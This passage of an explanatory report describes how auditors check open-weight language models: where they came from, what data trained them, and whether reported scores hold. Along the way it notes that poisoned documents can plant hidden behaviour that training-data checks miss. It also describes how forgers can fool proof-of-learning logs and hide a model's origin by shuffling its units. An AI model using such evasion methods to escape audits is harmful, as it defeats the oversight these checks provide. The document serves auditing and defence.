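5. Combination: merge the p-values from all the layers into one.

Suppose a layer has six units, and all of them pair with their counterparts except the third and fourth, which are swapped. The correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35), or 0.94, where 2 is the sum of the squared differences in position. Of the 720 possible orders, six give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is 6/720, or 0.8%. With thousands of units and dozens of layers, the p-value for related models is extremely small.

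An auditor who declares two models related whenever the p-value is below 1% will wrongly label 1% of independent pairs as related. This false-alarm rate follows mathematically for any training data, provided that the training method treated all hidden units alike. Zhu and colleagues had to measure the rate of missed relationships by experiment. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share an architecture, and 69 of those pairs were related. For every related pair, the p-value was too small for a computer's standard number format to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had received additional training equal to 37.5% of the original amount.

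A test that found all 69 related pairs could still have a true miss rate of up to about 4%, and possibly more, because many of the pairs share models. A tiny p-value also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third.

Comparing the two models' outputs worked much less well. By that measure, Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were.

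### Disguised models

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. This doesn't change the model's behavior, but the basic test fails because the units no longer line up by position. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that ignores position. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and moving the unit means moving both. The test pairs the units of the two models using one set, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. They agree if the models are related, even after shuffling, and disagree otherwise.

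This version still found the relationship after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers of a derivative from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to build Llama 3.2 3B. However, its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, although they behaved as they should on 141 independent pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran four tests at four stages of training and reported no false positives. However, the disguise-resistant test gave a p-value of 0.027 at the last stage, which an auditor using the common 5% threshold would have counted as evidence of copying. One value that low is unsurprising among 16 results, so an auditor should use a much stricter threshold, such as one in a billion, which would still have caught every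 related pair in the study.

### Queries, family trees and watermarks

Other methods need different kinds of access and fail in different ways.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test | Both models' weights | Whether two models share an origin | Does not show which came first |
| Comparing replies | The ability to query both models | Whether they respond unusually alike | Usually gives no exact p-value |
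| Rebuilding a family tree | The weights of many models | Which model probably came from which | Handles merged models poorly |
| Watermark | A mark that the developer planted, and often a secret key | Whether a model contains the mark | Later changes can erase it |

If a company offers a model as a service and keeps its weights private, auditors can only compare its replies with those of other models. Some methods use prompts chosen to draw different answers from independently trained models, so that matching answers suggest a common origin.

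A developer has to add a watermark before releasing the model. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. Anyone who knows the string can later type its beginning into a suspected copy and see whether the copy completes it. Other methods add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Watermarks that change how the software picks each word are of little use for open-weight models, because users can switch them off.

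According to Casper and colleagues, evaluations suggest that common changes such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Failing to find a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model is original. Few auditors will even have a watermark to look for. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of watermarks or any other way to trace the models, though some developers may use such methods without saying so.

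### Merging, distillation and scale

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If someone averages a medical and a legal version of Llama, an independence test should link the result to both versions and to Llama, but it can't measure how much each contributed. Casper and colleagues note that methods for reconstructing model family trees have concentrated on models with a single parent.

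Weight tests cannot detect distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because its weights did not start from the other model's. DeepSeek made its six small R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A weight test would link them to Qwen or Llama but not to R1, although they may have learned R1's mistakes. Casper and colleagues mention a new method that compares models' replies and might detect such links.

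Comparing every pair of models on a hub that hosts a million would take 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2, or about 500 billion, comparisons. At one second per pair, which is optimistic for large models, one computer would need about 16,000 years. If almost all the pairs were unrelated, a 5% significance threshold would also produce about 25 billion false positives. To expect fewer than one, the auditor would need a threshold below 2 in a trillion.

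Comparing each model only with likely ancestors takes much less computing. With a list of 2,000 original models, checking a million uploads would require two billion comparisons, or about 23 days on a thousand computers. This method would miss any model whose ancestor isn't on the list, and it wouldn't identify the intermediate steps. An auditor investigating a single model would need only 2,000 comparisons, which one computer could do in about half an hour at the same speed.

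### The Solar Open dispute

A South Korean dispute in January 2026 shows how easily similar weights can mislead. Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government-funded competition that required entrants to build their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

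The main evidence for the allegation that Upstage's Solar model came from GLM was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage denied the allegation and disclosed Solar's training records at a public session the next day. A researcher at the technology company Kakao also concluded that Solar did not come from GLM.

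Sionic AI later explained why its own evidence was weak. According to its page *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, LayerNorm weights in many language models are mostly positive and close together. Cosine similarity, the measure used, is high for any two such sets of numbers. For example, two unrelated lists with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Subtracting each list's average first lowers this to about zero. Sionic AI concluded that the original similarity, which the page gives as 0.99, means little without a baseline from other pairs of models.

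The failure of this evidence does not prove that Solar is original. Upstage's training records are better evidence, but they came from the company under suspicion, so an auditor would still have to check that they match the released weights.

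## Testing whether the weights match the stated training

Upstage's training records in the Solar dispute raise the question of whether the stated training produced the weights, and the same question applies to every open release. Publishing the data does not answer it, because a developer could also train on other documents or skip some of the published ones. Even a tiny difference can matter, since Souly and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour with only 250 documents.

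### Retraining and replaying

An auditor can test whether the weights came from the stated training by repeating some or all of it. In a retrain, the auditor repeats everything from the beginning. In a replay, the auditor starts from one of the developer's checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the weights the developer saved there.

| | Retrain | Replay |
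|---|---|---|
| What the developer must release | All the data and its order, training code, settings, random seeds, software versions | The same for the chosen stretch, plus the checkpoints at both ends and the optimiser state at the first |
| What the auditor compares | Test scores and prediction errors | The weights themselves |
| What counts as a match | A difference no larger than between several honest runs | A distance below a set tolerance, or identical weights if the developer used special software |
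| What a match shows | The recipe can produce a model like this one | Training on this data turns the first checkpoint into the second, within the tolerance |
| What stays open | Whether the developer used that recipe for the released weights | Every stretch that nobody replayed, and the origin of the first checkpoint |

The optimiser state is a set of running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. Without it, a replay of the training diverges from the original run at the first step. A common method stores two four-byte averages for each two-byte weight, so a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 700 gigabytes, of which the weights are 140. A developer that publishes only the weights saves four-fifths of the space but rules out an accurate replay.

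A random seed may not be enough to recover the data order, because ordinary training software can shuffle the data differently when the number of chips changes. An auditor with 16 chips who wants to replay a run that used thousands needs a record of which text the model was trained on at each step. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release of tools for this, along with more than 500 checkpoints of the language model OLMo.

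### Why honest runs differ

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips split long sums in different ways, and *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the small discrepancies can build up over a training run and produce different weights.

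Fixing the random seeds and using the software's deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that this generally doesn't guarantee identical results on another type of chip or with another version of the software.

The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the gap between the two results by the distance that training moved the weights:

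error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the developer's two checkpoints, Ŵ is the auditor's result, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, with one dimension per weight. If the developer's weights moved 10 units, the auditor's moved 10.2, and the two final sets of weights are 0.5 apart, the error is 0.5/10.1, or about 5%. To judge whether 5% is acceptable, the auditor replays the same stretch several times and measures how far apart the results are. Any change to the data that moves the weights less than that spread will go unnoticed.

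### A model with exactly repeatable training

The company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by making every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The team released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor or graphics card and should get exactly the same hash. The team restarted the run several times after engineering problems and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched.

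At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 chip would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and 2.4 years to check all 80,957. They propose sharing the work among many volunteers. If volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step, so someone has to assign the steps.

If every step matches, the published data alone produced the weights, though that data could still contain poisoned documents. The arithmetic library is Gensyn's proprietary software, so auditors depend on it unless they can inspect it or write a compatible version.

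Exactly repeatable training was about five times slower than training with standard software on the same 48 chips. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained its model on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, and the model averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

### What repeating the training costs

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough cost for repeating any training run. The table assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

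| What the auditor repeats | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, last 50 billion tokens of its base training | 3 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $420 |
| OLMo 2 1B, first 4 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 17,000 | $33,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1's base model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (the size of Apertus) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
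| 0.1% of the previous run | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 4,400 | $8,800 |

Donaghy and colleagues measured almost exactly this speed with standard software on eight H100s, but only 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip on 48 chips with a slow network. At the lower speed, the full 70-billion-parameter retrain would cost about $13 million. These estimates assume $2 an hour per chip, the price *Olmo 3* (2025) used to estimate the cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. Each 50-cent increase in the hourly price adds about $2.2 million to the full retrain and $2,200 to the 0.1% replay. The estimates are probably a little low, as DeepSeek's own figure for its base model was $5.6 million.

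Retraining is now affordable for small models. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a model in the class of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for no more than $5,090.

An auditor needs at least 16 H100s to replay even a short part of a large model's training run, because a 700-gigabyte checkpoint does not fit in the memory of eight. Replaying 0.1% of the run on 16 H100s would take about 11 days.

A 0.1% replay is also weak evidence if the auditor chooses the stretch at random. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and secretly added data in 1% of the stretches between them. One replay would have a 1% chance of covering an affected stretch. To have a 95% chance of covering at least one, the auditor would have to replay about 260 stretches, at a cost of $2.3 million. With 10,000 checkpoints, the stretches would be shorter, and replaying the required 295 or so would cost roughly $260,000, but the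 developer would have to store 7,000 terabytes. If half of the stretches had extra data, five replays would have a 97% chance of covering at least one of them.

### Proof-of-learning

Auditors can save money by choosing the stretches more cleverly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the following procedure:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings, which examples each step used, and a hash of those examples.
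2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The auditor tests whether the first weights look like random numbers from the stated distribution. If training began from an existing model, the auditor asks for that model's log too.
4. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass through the data.
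5. The auditor replays those stretches and rejects the log if any result is further from the developer's than the tolerance allows.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes in the weights because they expected forged training histories to contain sudden jumps. They designed the method for ownership disputes, in which a thief has the final weights but not their training history. They wanted faking a history to take at least as much work as training the model.

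*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this check can be defeated. A forger who knows the selection rule can steer the auditor towards chosen stretches of training, and can hide false steps within the tolerance. The paper concluded that nobody can make the check provably secure without a better theory of how training works. Jia is also an author of the earlier paper.

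For an audit of training data, a log that lists the wrong data is a bigger problem than one that took little compute to fake. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace some examples in a log with others that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set out to verify the data itself, even against a developer with plenty of computing power. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and has to choose the random seed in a particular way before training:

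1. Seed: the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a short number of its choice, and hashes the result. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document produces a completely different order, so the developer can't design false data afterwards to fit the weights.
2. Memorisation: a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For each stretch, the auditor takes 1% of the documents and compares the model's error on them with its error on text held out of training. The advantage should jump at the checkpoint right after that stretch.
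3. Movement: the auditor plots how far the weights moved in each stretch and looks for spikes.
4. Replay: the auditor replays the suspicious stretches and, if the budget allows, some random ones.

They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by simulating several kinds of false claim.

| False claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the second run's early data | Caught: the weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of the earlier documents |
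| The developer fills that jump with averages of the two checkpoints | Caught: the averaged checkpoints show no memorisation |
| The developer skips part of the listed data | The memorisation test flags even small omissions, and a replay can confirm them |
| The developer adds unlisted data to one stretch | The memorisation test misses it; movement and replay caught 50% extra data of the same kind and 5% of a different kind |
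| The developer adds a modest amount of data in a few stretches, such as copyrighted books or poisoned documents | Missed |
| The developer slightly edits the weights to plant a hidden behaviour | Missed |

The method is therefore better at exposing a largely false training history than at finding a few hidden documents. Its new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training, before any replays. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about $114,000. This is 13 times the cost of replaying 0.1% of the run, but the tests cover every stretch of it.

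The memorisation test also works on models whose developers did not choose the seed this way, if they published the data order. Choi and colleagues ran it on Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. In the middle of training, memorisation peaked at the checkpoints expected from the published order, and the pattern was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one. This is good evidence that Pythia's developers used most of that data in that order, though a few extra documents would not have changed the pattern.

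The seed rule can't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material as it goes.

### Repeating part of OLMo's training

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to an outside replay in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They resumed OLMo 2 1B from the checkpoint before its last 50 billion tokens, using the optimiser state and data order that Ai2, OLMo's developer, had released. They replaced 0.135% of the tokens to measure what a model retains of a single document, so their run can't confirm Ai2's weights. It does show that Ai2 released enough for outsiders to attempt a replay.

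Banaei and colleagues' measurements also suggest another way to compare models. Ai2 had repeated this training stage with a different data order. The average log-probability per token differed by 0.0001 between two of Ai2's models on documents that were in neither run. The altered model differed from Ai2's by 0.024 on such documents, and by 0.042 on scientific papers, which made up most of the inserted text. An auditor who retrains a model could treat a shift like this as a sign that the original data contained extra text, and of what that text was about. However, Banaei and colleagues could not rule out that hardware differences contributed, and they made the change late in training, when fewer steps remained to overwrite it.

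Donaghy and colleagues classify OLMo, Pythia and Apertus as models whose recipes outsiders with enough resources can follow to produce a similar model, but not identical weights. An approximate replay of the training can still expose large falsehoods, so they go too far in concluding that nobody can check the training steps of such models. For the first version of Apertus, an auditor would next need to find out whether the public checkpoints include the optimiser state. Sixteen open releases in Mozilla's review have no data recipe, so outsiders can neither replay their training nor retrain them.

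### Membership tests

If an auditor suspects that a developer trained a model on a document it didn't disclose, the auditor can use a membership test to look for traces of the document in the model. The simplest version checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. But models also assign high probabilities to clichés and simple prose, even when they weren't in the training data.

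Many early studies compared old documents the model had seen with newer ones it had not, so a test could score well just by telling old text from new. Banaei and colleagues instead paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, and randomly chose one of each pair to go into the training data. Tests that used only the model's probabilities then scored at most 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5.

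Comparing the model with a reference model that has not seen the document helps. Banaei and colleagues had an almost ideal reference in Ai2's own run, which used the same data except for the replaced tokens, and the score rose to 0.77. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of those the model had seen. If an auditor tested 100,000 documents and the model had trained on 200 of them, the test would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 1,000 of the others.

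More reference models may not solve this. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters each. The best score was just under 0.7 for models that had seen each document once.

Training is easier to detect when the model has seen a paper repeatedly or when papers are tested as a collection. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test detected 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. For a collection, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training with 80% power at the 5% significance level. With an earlier checkpoint as the reference, which is more realistic, the test needed 87 pairs.

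To run this test, a publisher with 87 articles would also need 87 similar articles that were definitely not in the model's training data. Without them, the result can be badly misleading. Training the altered model on scientific papers also made similar papers outside its training data more predictable, and this effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general objection. Proving that a model was trained on a document requires knowing how often the test would wrongly flag that document, which would require versions of the model trained without it. The paper recommends planting evidence in advance. For example, a website owner could invent 1,000 sentences, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest secret. The published sentence would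 have only a 0.1% chance of being the most predictable of the 1,000 for a model that was not trained on it. Getting a model to reproduce long passages of a text can also be sound evidence.

### Cryptographic proofs

In theory, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a stated training program on particular data, without revealing the data or the weights. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training, but producing it is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading system needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 80,957 steps of Gensyn's model would take 2.3 years, and each of those steps involves far more arithmetic than a VGG-11 step.

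Liang and colleagues avoid the cost by having the developer prove how well the model's weights predict test text. The developer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. Liang and colleagues estimate that the main calculations would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Although the system's name is short for "proof of training", it does not show what data produced the weights. It is useful when a model's weights are secret, but anyone can run the same test directly on an open-weight model.

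### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

Within months of R1's release, many groups tried to match its performance, using public data in place of the data DeepSeek had withheld. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the results. Most projects below distilled R1's answers into a Qwen model, as DeepSeek had done for its smaller models. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

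| Project | Parameters | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 32 billion | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | 76,000, then 3,600 | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 32 billion | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| s1K-1.1 | 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek's own | 7 billion | 800,000 | 55.5 |
| Open-R1 | 7 billion | Part of a set of 220,000 | 36.7 |

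These projects confirmed that the method works, at least at 32 billion parameters. But they can't show what DeepSeek trained its models on, because very different data can lead to the same score. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's score with about a tenth as many examples, all of them in mathematics, whereas DeepSeek's set also included code and general writing. Several groups also started from different models than DeepSeek did, using versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

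Other groups repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The replications that Zhang and colleagues compared started from models with at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek built R1 from a base model with 671 billion. These replications support DeepSeek's claim that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning, but they don't show how DeepSeek produced R1's weights.

To let an outsider verify even R1's last training stage, DeepSeek would have to release the checkpoint that stage started from, the optimiser state, the settings, the full set of prompts, and a log of the model's answers and their rewards. The log is needed because the model picks its words partly at random, so an auditor who generated new answers would be training it on different data.

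## Reproducing reported test results

Rerunning a developer's tests costs far less than retraining the model, because the auditor only has to run the finished model. But two people can run the same weights on the same test and get different scores, so an auditor whose score differs from the reported one has to work out whether the cause is chance, a difference in method or a false claim.

### The rerun procedure

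The auditor starts by copying the developer's conditions as exactly as possible:

- Weights: the pinned version, stored with the same number of digits per weight.
- Prompts: the full text around each question, including any instructions. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without its developer's own prompt.
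- Sampling settings: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, and the maximum length of an answer. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI investigated complaints about odd scores for its Kimi models and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.
- Tools: the programs that the model may use, and how many tokens it may spend on a task.
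- Test and scoring code: the exact version of both. A score on "MATH" may refer to MATH-500, a subset with 500 problems.
- Attempts: how many times the model tries each question, and whether the score is the average or counts any success. A model that solves a problem half the time scores 50% on average, but 94% if one success in four tries is enough.

The auditor then runs the test, saves every answer and compares the scores. If there is a gap, it is best to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The auditor can apply different scoring code to the saved answers without running the model again, and can count how many answers hit the length limit. If the limit cut off 40 of 1,000 answers, and the model would have got 83% of those right, the limit alone explains a gap of 3.3 points. After that, the auditor changes one setting at a time.

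Developers rarely publish enough detail for others to reproduce their test results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the model and test combinations lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' reports gave none of these settings, while the outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of them. Some of the missing details may be in papers that the researchers' database doesn't capture.

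Reruns are also rare. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### A three-point gap

Suppose a developer reports 83% on a test of 1,000 questions and the auditor gets 80%. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference would be

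1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. The gap is smaller than that, so the result is inconclusive.

This margin allows for luck in which questions are on the test. Both runs used the same questions, so comparing the runs question by question removes that luck. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the developer's run got right, *c* the number that only the auditor's run got right, and *n* the total. The margin is then 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

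| Only the developer's run right | Only the auditor's run right | Gap | 95% margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 136 | 3 points | 3.4 points | Inconclusive |
| 80 | 50 | 3 points | 2.2 points | The runs differ |
| 50 | 20 | 3 points | 1.6 points | The runs differ |

The top row shows what two unrelated runs would produce. Two runs of the same weights usually agree on most questions, so their results should look more like the lower rows. Even a real difference doesn't show that the developer lied, since a missing line in the prompt could cause it.

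If the developer published only the total, the auditor can repeat the test to measure how much the score varies. Suppose the developer reported 83%, and the auditor's ten runs average 80% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A single run under the same conditions would rarely reach 83%, more than three standard deviations above the average. The auditor should also ask whether the developer reported its best run. With this much variation, the best of five runs would be about 0.9 points above the average, which would explain less than a third of the gap.

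### Checking results as they come in

Auditors often look at results partway through a test and decide whether to continue. With an ordinary significance test, this makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor checks five times and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who never stops checking will eventually reject any true claim.

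Their method lets the auditor stop at any time and choose the next questions in light of earlier answers. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim. Suppose the claim is that a model answers at least 83% of questions correctly in every major subject, and the auditor suspects that it gets only 60% in geometry. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and draws geometry questions at random:

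1. After each correct answer, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72.
2. After each wrong answer, the auditor multiplies it by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35.
3. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim.

If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many questions the auditor asks. Four correct answers and six wrong ones bring it to about 46, so ten questions can be enough to reject the claim. In some experiments, Zhou and colleagues reached conclusions with as few as 20 observations.

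Detecting a small shortfall still takes many questions. If the claimed overall score is 83% and the true rate is 80%, an auditor who bets on exactly 80% needs roughly 1,000 questions on average. An auditor who looks for subjects where the model is weak can't use the results to estimate its average score.

### Contamination

Rerunning a test can't reveal contamination. If a model memorised the answers during training, it will give them again in the auditor's run and get the same inflated score.

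With the training data, the auditor can look for the test questions directly:

1. Split each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words, and search the data for them.
2. Read a sample of the matches. A question that quotes a famous speech will match many harmless pages, so the auditor checks whether the rest of the question and the answer are there too.
3. Score the matched and unmatched questions separately.
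4. Compare the difference with that of a model that did not train on the matched pages.

Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions appear in the model's training data. The model gets 95 of those right (95%) and 735 of the other 900 (81.7%), so it scores 83% overall. The 13-point difference between the two groups suggests memorisation, unless a model that never saw the pages containing the 100 questions has the same difference, in which case those questions are probably just easier.

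An open corpus lets the auditor search the training data for test questions and recalculate the score without the ones found there. If the developer also released checkpoints and the data order, the auditor can see whether the model's performance on a question jumped just after training on the page that contained it. The search misses translated and reworded questions, so finding no matches does not prove that the model never trained on the test material.

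An auditor without access to the training data can give the model the first half of a test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion suggests that the model memorised the question, but failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the question wasn't in the training data. Membership tests, which estimate whether a text was used in training, are unreliable for single documents, especially ones as short as a typical test question.

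Auditors can also compare scores on public questions with scores on new or private ones. In an evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used both SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, and PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
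| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's model is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points behind on the private one. Contamination could cause this pattern, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores as DeepSeek's model. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. A fairer comparison would use private questions of the same type and difficulty as the public ones.

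### Defective test questions

Rerunning a test can also reproduce its faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's instructions, files and scoring rules. It reported major defects, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor defects in another 15.1%.

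| Subject | Tasks | Share with a major defect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Information retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The defects were of three types. Some instructions leave out something the test requires, such as the order in which to sort a list. Some tasks need a program that isn't installed on the test machine. Other tasks have a wrong answer key, or scoring code that rejects correct answers over a detail such as a missing line break. Most defects in mathematics tests were in the instructions, and about half of those in safety tests were in the scoring.

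The 25.7% is an estimate, because the agent makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 defects that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently decided to fix. The agent found 14 of the 21, and 58% of its findings matched one of these defects. Some of its other findings were real defects that the maintainers had missed. On two scientific benchmarks, 41% and 50% of its findings strictly matched known defects. The true share of defective tasks could be noticeably lower than 25.7%, or higher if the agent missed more defective tasks than it wrongly flagged sound ones.

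Removing tasks flagged as defective raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the models' rankings. An auditor should report the score with and without the defective tasks, and should choose which to remove before seeing which ones the model failed, because removing only failed tasks would raise any model's score. Defective tasks that the model passed are also worth checking. If a test required something the instructions never mentioned, a model that passed it may have seen the solution in training.

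### Why hosted copies differ

Many auditors can't afford the hardware for a large model, so they pay a hosting company to run it. The hosted copy may not behave like the released weights, for several reasons:

- Compression: the host quantizes the weights to save money.
- Prompts: the host adds its own instructions, or uses the wrong chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins.
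- Settings: the host ignores the requested temperature or cuts answers short.
- Faulty software: the program that runs the model mishandles long answers or requests to use a tool.
- Substitution: the host runs an older version or a cheaper model.

A host can also change its copy of an open model later without changing the name. Michaelov and colleagues describe the same problem with closed models. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers, on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Neither of those versions of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

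### Testing hosts against the released weights

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 hosted copies of four of Meta's Llama models from nine companies. They compared the wording of the replies instead of the scores:

1. They chose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from both the host and the released weights. For the smaller models, they also used coding problems and general instructions.
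2. They measured how similar two replies were by counting the positions at which both had the same character.
3. They added the average similarity between two replies from the weights to the average between two from the host, then subtracted twice the average between one reply from each. The result is close to zero if the two copies are the same.
4. They estimated how often chance alone would produce a result that large, and counted a difference if the p-value was below 1%.
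5. They did this for the weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and flagged a copy only if it differed from both in at least half of ten repeated tests.

Suppose two replies from the weights match at 20% of positions, two replies from the host match at 30%, and a reply from the weights matches one from the host at 18%. The result is 20 + 30 − 2 × 18, or 14 points. The host's replies are less varied than they should be, and they differ from those of the weights.

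The test flagged 11 of the 31 copies, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms is less than one. In one printed example, all three of Perplexity's continuations gave a book the same publisher and year, while those from the released weights varied. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. When Gao and colleagues wrote, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output.

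Each audit cost less than $1. In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time with ten replies per prompt, so some altered copies probably passed. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was one of the companies that passed every audit. The paper discloses this and states that the team told no host about the work before publication.

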